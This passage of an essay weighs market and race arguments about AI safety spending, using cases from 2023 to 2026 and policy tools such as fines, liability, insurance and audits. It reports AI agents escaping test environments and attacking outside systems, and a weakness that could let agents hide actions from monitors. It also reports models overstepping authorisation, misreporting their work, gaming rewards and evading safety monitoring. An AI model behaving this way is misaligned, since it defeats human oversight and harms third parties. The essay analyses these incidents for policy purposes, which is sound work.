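Driverless cars look like a better case for the market argument, because crashes are visible and companies need permission to operate. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and state officials accused the company of not properly disclosing the dragging.

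Cruise then withdrew its fleet nationwide. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had resumed driving in some places by May 2024, with human safety drivers. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Cruise no longer runs a robotaxi service.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept growing. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it had raised $16 billion and was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Oh reported in Sherwood News that Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in about ten US cities by late March, up from 50,000 in May 2024. Waymo's fleet had passed 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2025.

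Cruise's state and federal fines totaled about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing permission to operate was far more serious, because Cruise could not win customers or gather driverless experience while Waymo did both. Safety was probably not the only reason Cruise closed, since General Motors also cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

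The person Cruise's car dragged was not a passenger, and the state stopped the service before customers had much chance to react. The case is therefore better evidence that a regulator can make safety a condition of doing business than that buyers will demand it. The state's action also depended on officials obtaining the facts, and a company that operates a harmful AI system privately may be the only one with the records.

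Evidence about rare harms builds up slowly, even on public roads. Waymo had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025. US traffic causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving over that distance would involve about two deaths, too few to measure a difference in fatal risk precisely. Investigators can learn sooner from injuries and minor collisions, which are much more common and often have similar causes to fatal crashes. For AI, nobody knows which small failures would best predict a catastrophe, and the system in Karnofsky's story would avoid the small failures people might notice.

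### The Boeing 737 MAX

Decker cited aviation as an example of engineers fixing one fault at a time. The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case, because commercial pressure helped put a hidden fault into an aircraft that regulators approved. Boeing launched it in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus model. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

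Airlines wanted pilots who already flew older 737s to be able to switch without costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required. Airlines did not want their planes to crash, but they could not see the danger, and their demand for cheaper training gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software.

False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and the US ban lasted 20 months.

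The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The repair included making the software compare both sensors, which would have cost a small fraction of that if Boeing had done it from the start. The prospect of a large loss therefore does not guarantee caution if managers underestimate the risk or care more about the next sale. Airlines still bought the aircraft after the crashes. United Airlines ordered 200 in June 2021, after regulators had approved the repair. Airlines had few alternatives, since Airbus was the only other large supplier and had a long waiting list.

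Regulators could ground every 737 MAX because they knew where the aircraft were, and investigators could use flight recorders to trace the crashes to a particular piece of software. Unlike Boeing, AI developers can sometimes replace a faulty model within days, as OpenAI did. But they cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and Bengio and colleagues say that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a particular output. Most general LLMs can also be sold without anything like an aircraft's safety certificate. The largest difference is how much harm the first failure can do. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes, but a first AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the fault.

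## What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026 when safety was costly

Regulators took Cruise's cars off the road and grounded the 737 MAX, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves whether to stop, so their choices test the market and race arguments more directly. If the market argument is right, we would expect companies to pay for safety when a fault would hurt their customers or sales, and if the race argument is right, we would expect them to skimp on it when a rival is close and outsiders cannot see the danger. Spending before anyone gets hurt is stronger evidence than spending after a public disaster, when almost any company would spend something.

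### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the time to isolate its training systems, monitor them more closely and strengthen its alignment training. OpenAI kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

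In an August statement, OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had been very costly and had delayed its research. Fortune reported outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power used to investigate the attack, which is small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs to develop. The pause probably cost more because it slowed progress on the company's next models. OpenAI did not lose sales, since it kept serving customers and continued its smaller training runs. Even so, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* points out that the company launched GPT-6 Astra a little under two months after its previous major family of models.

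OpenAI paid for all this after the attack, when it had obvious legal and political reasons to act. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The July pause therefore gives the market argument little support, because it shows that a public failure can make a company spend money, and few supporters of the race argument would deny that.

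OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The incident was much less serious than the July attack, but OpenAI stopped more of its work, including all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI treated a near miss as a reason to stop, although the July attack had already drawn a lot of attention to the company.

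Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI has ended the pause but now trains its most capable models without internet access, and will continue to do so until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. Models that practise offline may learn less about using live websites, so this could eventually set OpenAI back more than the 11-day pause did. OpenAI also used a great deal of computing power to run agents that tried to break out of its systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, so the testing clearly improved safety to some extent.

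It is harder to say how much OpenAI's security overhaul improved safety. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

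### Models that OpenAI held back

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI accepted the delay before Astra itself had hurt anyone. But the delay was short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

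Safety measures also burdened customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity. If a check flags a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business is using the model through its own software, the task stops. OpenAI did not say how often these interruptions would happen. They resemble the wrongful refusals that researchers measure in smaller models.

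OpenAI also tried to profit from its caution. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it advertises "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI would be unlikely to advertise alignment if it thought buyers were indifferent to it, so this is good evidence for the market argument.

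But buyers reward the appearance of alignment. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a different kind of unauthorised attack in simulations. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the model's safety documentation, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A customer who read only the advertisement would have trusted the model too much.

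OpenAI gave up more in late September, when it cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that for anything regarding safety and alignment, "there's a trade-off". OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against keeping the model within its limits. This is a performance tax in Leike's sense, because a model that stops to ask permission finishes less work on its own.

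GPT-6.1 Astra never returned under that name. It had been planned for October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later depending on the October date. In the meantime, OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had released at its September developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

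OpenAI has not said how much revenue it lost, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of the scale. If a company sells $1 billion of AI services a week and an improved model would raise sales by 3%, a 17-day delay costs it about $73 million in sales and a 47-day delay about $201 million. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed, and smaller if most were satisfied with the older model or the company used the time to improve the next one.

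OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra contradicts a strong version of the race argument, in which no company gives up a release while a rival is close. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing intensely for business customers. But the model's faults would have hurt those customers directly, and outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI shelved it out of concern for the public or to protect its own reputation.

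OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. It also tightened the cybersecurity safeguards, which could interfere with some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that the new model did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Gains that large could hide a considerable alignment tax, so the lower price does not show that the safeguards cost nothing.

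Shelving one model did not stop dangerous abilities from growing. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released publicly with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

### What Anthropic paid for, and when

Anthropic took several expensive precautions before it knew of any serious incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company caught its Mythos Preview model learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. For example, the model gamed a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

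By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally trained the model on its chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and removed those until they were fixed. The freeze took up staff time and delayed new environments, though Anthropic does not say that training stopped.

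In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The faults were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the April repairs prevented. It does suggest that Anthropic had two reasons to make them, since a model that learns to fake success is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, which makes the repairs a plausible case of a negative alignment tax.

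Anthropic made its largest visible sacrifice at about the same time. In early April it decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training new models to working on safeguards and security. The product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure) and the work took three months, the engineers' time would have cost about $19 million, and the delay to new features may have cost more.

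Much of this work protected Anthropic. Thieves who copied its models could sell access to them or use them against the company, and a leak of customer data would drive buyers away. The transfer fits the market argument well, but it is weaker evidence that a company would spend as much to prevent harm only to third parties.

In July, Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most training had resumed, though some environments were still out of use. Like OpenAI's first pause, these disruptions came after the harm.

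### Checks that failed without anyone noticing

Safety testing, especially by outside organisations, had been largely overlooked in the April work. Anthropic had relied mainly on the test environment being configured correctly, with no second barrier if somebody got it wrong. For most tests, it reviewed only a sample of the records, and only after the tests had finished.

The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed its own failure two days earlier, not because of a customer complaint or Anthropic's own monitoring. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

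Another safeguard was missing for much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's chats with contractors did not go through the filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. That is a large gap for a company with a reputation for caution, even if most of the 133 million chats were harmless.

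None of this establishes that Anthropic left out checks to save money or keep up with OpenAI. People make mistakes in complicated systems, and the company disclosed these itself. But customers could not see that a filter was off on other people's chats, so the company lost no sales while it was off. The flawed training environments fit the race argument better, because Anthropic was creating environments at a record pace, its checks fell behind, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

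### Promises that depended on rivals

Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. Axios reports that Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, it would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Part of its reasoning, Axios reports, was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

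Anthropic's change is the clearest evidence from the companies' conduct for the race argument. The company made it before any of the year's incidents and gave competition as a reason. That reasoning may be correct, and in some formal race models a leader can also be more cautious when its lead is larger. But the change removes the commitment in the situation where the public would need it most, when several companies are close together and all are tempted to hurry.

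OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make a sudden collapse in standards less likely, but one company's carelessness can still lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

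OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards, but that is not evidence that it has done so. In August 2026, the companies did almost the opposite of what their policies might suggest. OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did suspend some risky training environments, so the companies' actions differed less than their public positions. Still, a written policy seems to be a poor guide to what a company will do under pressure.

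Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its safety framework because its models were reaching the framework's highest danger levels. The company also planned to introduce safeguards earlier in development.

### What the public figures leave out

Published figures on the share of staff, money and computing power that AI companies give to safety are hard to interpret. Anthropic says it moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but does not say how many engineers it has or how many already worked on safety. "Reliability" can include preventing ordinary outages, so the number is not a count of people working on alignment.

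In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. The team was to use it over four years. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share. We therefore can't use a pledge like this to judge whether the 5% that Gan assumes in his race model is realistic.

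The table lists the main cases. "Before" and "after" refer to harm that the company knew about at the time.

| Case | Date | Visible cost | Before or after harm | Argument it fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a clause on rivals' safeguards | April 2025 | None; allows cheaper safeguards later | Before | Race |
| Anthropic leaves filters off contractor chats | May 2025 to April 2026 | None; a safeguard was missing | Before | Race, or simple error |
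| Anthropic discards some training | February 2026 | Three days of training | Before | Market |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | February 2026 | None; avoids a possible long delay | Before | Race |
| Anthropic freezes its training environments | April 2026 | About a month without changes | Before | Market |
| Anthropic moves engineers | April to early summer 2026 | About 150 engineers and most new features | Before | Market |
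| OpenAI pauses after the Hugging Face attack | July to August 2026 | Two weeks for some training, longer for a large run | After | Either |
| Anthropic suspends risky environments | July to August 2026 | Several weeks of some training | After | Either |
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Part of its development and release | Before harm from this model | Market |
| OpenAI pauses again | September 2026 | 11 days, then training without internet access | After a minor incident | Market, weakly |
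| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | 17 to 47 days before a replacement | Before release | Market |

The companies accepted costs that lasted days or weeks, often to address faults that could also have hurt their own business. But Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have required a pause of unknown length if the safety problem proved difficult. The best counterexample to this pattern is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos models, giving up sales to protect other people.

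We can't infer from eleven cases at two companies how often AI developers pay for safety. The companies chose to disclose most of what the public knows about these decisions, and a company is more likely to announce a pause than a warning it ignored. Suppose safety would cost a company money in ten decisions. It pays in three and announces them all. It doesn't pay in the other seven, and only one of those becomes public. Outsiders would see the company pay in three of four cases, although it paid in three of ten.

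OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them unusual reasons to look responsible. A developer that gives its models away, or uses them only for its own work, might behave differently. Outsiders also cannot know what would have happened without the safety problem, since OpenAI might have replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with a better model in November anyway.

### Calls for a common pace

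The companies' leaders think competition makes caution harder. In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

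Anthropic offered to act alone on evaluators, but Amodei treated slowing down as a matter for the whole industry. The difference suggests a good deal about the company's incentives, since evaluators cost relatively little and might help rivals trust each other, while slowing down could make a company lose its competitive position. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had similarly distinguished putting safety ahead of speed within one company from preventing a race to the bottom across the field. It said the second needed coordination between governments and companies that others could verify.

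If the market rewarded caution enough, Anthropic could slow down alone and expect to gain customers. Its request for coordination suggests that it does not expect this, at least for longer delays. A company might also make such a request to restrain a faster rival or reassure investors, but those motives also depend on speed being commercially valuable, so they lend little support to the claim that the market rewards caution.

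By November the companies were competing as openly as before. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and said the new model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

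## Whether law, insurance and public money can change the price

Companies that compete this openly are unlikely to accept long delays on their own, so governments, courts and funders may have to change the cost of skipping safety. In the earlier worked example, skipping alignment was profitable when the developer saved more than it lost in sales and in its own share of the harm. Each policy changes one of these amounts. Fines and lawsuits make the developer pay more after skipping alignment, and a ban reduces what the unaligned product can earn. Insurance replaces an occasional large loss with a regular premium. Audits help buyers and officials see what the developer skipped, and public money can make the safe options cheaper.

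### Fines and access to the market

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks their models pose. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, caps fines for these developers at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

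Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion last year and could save €1 billion by skipping some safety work. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so the developer would come out €400 million ahead even if it was certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is 25%, the expected fine falls to €150 million, which would deter the developer only from skipping work that costs less than 0.75% of turnover.

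Actual fines may deter even less. The Commission has to keep them proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. A company's sales may also have grown by the time it pays. If sales triple to €60 billion, a €600 million fine is 1% of that year's sales. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps could restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. For a company that could earn 10% a year on its money, a €600 million fine due in five years is equivalent to about €373 million today.

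The power to restrict sales is potentially much stronger. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a developer's own promises to reduce a risk binding. If the developer in the example makes €2 billion a year in profit from European customers, its expected losses are as follows:

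| Sanction | Certain to be caught | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €300 million | €150 million |
| Maximum fine and one year without EU sales | €2.6 billion | €1.3 billion | €650 million |
| Maximum fine and two years without EU sales | €4.6 billion | €2.3 billion | €1.15 billion |

The fine alone never outweighs the €1 billion saving. The fine plus a year without European sales outweighs it at a 50% chance of being caught, and the fine plus two years does so at 25%. If the developer had to do the skipped work before returning to the market, it would also lose most of the original saving.

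However, Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and the penalty under Article 101 for refusing is another fine. This is weaker than California's power to suspend Cruise's permits, although many European businesses would probably stop using a model that the Commission wanted withdrawn. The threat of losing European sales also deters a developer only up to the value of those sales. If the safety work cost €2.5 billion a year, the developer would save money by leaving Europe. A company that used a dangerous model only for its own research would have no sales to lose.

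### What the EU had enforced by December 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, says supervision had been very cooperative until then.

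In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

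Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Until then, the Commission had sent Anthropic and OpenAI only requests for information. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence about whether one will follow.

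The attacks happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the law applies to the developer only after containment has failed. This is a serious gap if Shah is right that a misaligned model can cause trouble more easily inside the company that built it.

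The chance of being caught also depends on what officials can check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several advocacy groups warn EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims and to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They want stricter enforcement, but their point about verification holds regardless, since even a large penalty deters little if officials rarely learn of a breach.

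### Liability for harm too large to pay

A lawsuit can make a developer pay for harm even if no regulator anticipated it. But no company can pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only $500 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $50 billion. Its financial incentive to prevent the disaster is therefore only a twentieth of the expected harm.

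In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm through conduct that also risked a catastrophe. These damages go beyond compensating the victim, so the developer would pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. Weil would also hold developers of dangerous systems liable without proof of negligence and require them to carry liability insurance.

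Suppose the conduct that carries the 1% risk of disaster also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident that costs $100 million. The expected harm beyond what the company could pay is 1% of $950 billion, or $9.5 billion. To make the company take this into account, a court would have to award $47.5 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happened, because 20% of $47.5 billion is $9.5 billion. The company could only just afford that. If the risk of disaster were 2%, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the company could not pay, so it would again have too little reason to avoid the risk.

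The award in the example is also 475 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil accepts that this would have to change. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. If one expert estimated 1% and another 0.01%, their recommended awards would differ by a factor of 100.

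Weil's proposal also works only if the smaller accidents happen and resemble the disaster. It suits a model that breaks out of a test environment, because the same weak containment could have let out a more dangerous model. It would do little about a model that behaves well until it has the power to cause a catastrophe. Even so, the threat of very large damages after a near miss would give developers a reason to care about dangers their customers ignore. I don't think ordinary compensation would have a comparable effect.

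The US government has not adopted anything like this, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the White House's AI task force will examine whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several leading developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

### What insurers will cover

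Insurance can reward safety before anything goes wrong. Suppose a business wants cover for a $100 million loss that has a 2% chance of happening in a year, or 0.5% with better safeguards. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the safeguards cut the annual premium from $2 million to $500,000, so the business saves money if they cost less than $1.5 million a year. But the insurer has to know whether the safeguards work, so it has a reason to inspect them.

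Insurers have been wary of covering AI because they have little history on which to base premiums, and because a fault in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

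When an insurer excludes AI losses, the business that uses the AI bears them. That could support the market argument, because a business without cover has more reason to choose a safer product or demand that the developer accept the risk. But the exclusion does not help outsiders whom nobody compensates, and a business that underestimates the danger may go without cover.

A few insurers tie cover to inspections. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, sells insurance for AI agents along with audits against its own safety standard. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses AI tools and covers losses when they perform below expectations. These companies profit from persuading customers that AI is risky enough to insure and that their audits make it safer. But they also lose money if they insure unsafe systems too cheaply, so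 they have a better incentive than a paid adviser to judge safety accurately.

Insurance suits small, frequent losses, such as those from a chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund, because insurers can learn from the claims. No private insurer could fully cover a $1 trillion disaster. Legally requiring developers to insure against one would therefore act as a ban unless the government required less cover or covered the rest itself. If the government covered the rest without charging developers for the risk, they would lose their reason to reduce that risk.

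### Audits and a cost that every rival pays

A safety cost does less harm to a developer if its competitors have to pay it too. Suppose two companies evenly split a market worth 100 in profit, and safety work would cost each of them 10. If only one does the work, it releases its product later and its share falls from 50 to 30.

| | Rival does the work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company does the work | 40 | 20 |
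| Company skips it | 70 | 50 |

Doing the work alone reduces the company's profit by 30, from 50 to 20. If a law makes both companies do it, each loses only 10, because neither loses customers to the other. The law still needs a penalty, because a company that cheats while its rival obeys gains 30. If officials detect only half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 60 to outweigh that gain.

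New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Its fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones are tiny compared with a leading developer's spending, so the law will have to work mainly through disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. An audit could matter more than a small fine because it may reveal a fault that buyers and officials would otherwise never see. If they then rejected the unsafe system, developers would have less reason to cut corners, as in the two-team race.

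The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets out similar measures for companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the whole arrangement. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

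The signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the quality of what it does will be harder to judge, because the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. California has passed laws to create a validation process for AI auditors, which might make that harder.

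Competitors that did not sign the accord also avoid its costs. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The signatories' plan to meet regularly to set standards also carries a legal risk, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law would avoid much of this problem because companies could follow the same standards without having to agree on them with each other. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluations and stronger internal risk management.

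### How much compliance costs

Published estimates of what AI rules cost tend to come from organisations with an interest in the answer. In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the draft EU AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It drew on a study commissioned by the European Commission, which had proposed the law. The researchers who did the study, including a team at the Centre for European Policy Studies, replied that the Center for Data Innovation had exaggerated the cost by treating companies as if they were not already taking any of the required precautions.

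The Commission's study estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. These figures are for high-risk uses such as hiring software, and testing a leading model for dangerous abilities would cost much more. But they show that a fixed cost can take up a much larger share of a small company's sales than a large one's. Spending €330,000 on setup would take 16.5% of a year's revenue at a company with €2 million in annual sales, and less than 0.002% at one with €20 billion.

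### Public money for work that does not sell

Governments and charities can also pay for safety work directly, but they may fund work that a company would have done anyway. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that public funders should favour alignment work that greatly reduces large-scale risks but adds little to a product's usefulness. Companies already have strong reasons to make their products more useful. They are likely to neglect other alignment work because of competition and externalities, and because improvements in usefulness are easier to measure.

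Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first would make AI assistants more reliable and reduce risk by 10 units, but there is a 90% chance that a company would pay for it anyway. The second would study how models learn to deceive and reduce risk by only 4 units, with a 10% chance that a company would pay for it. The funder's money would therefore reduce risk by an expected 1 unit if spent on the first project and 3.6 units if spent on the second.

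Guest and colleagues suggest several candidates for such funding, including ways to detect unusual behaviour, research on AI that avoids seeking power, and deliberately misaligned models for researchers to study. They admit that experts disagree about which work has the best ratio. A funder with a large budget should move on to more commercially useful projects after funding the best neglected ones.

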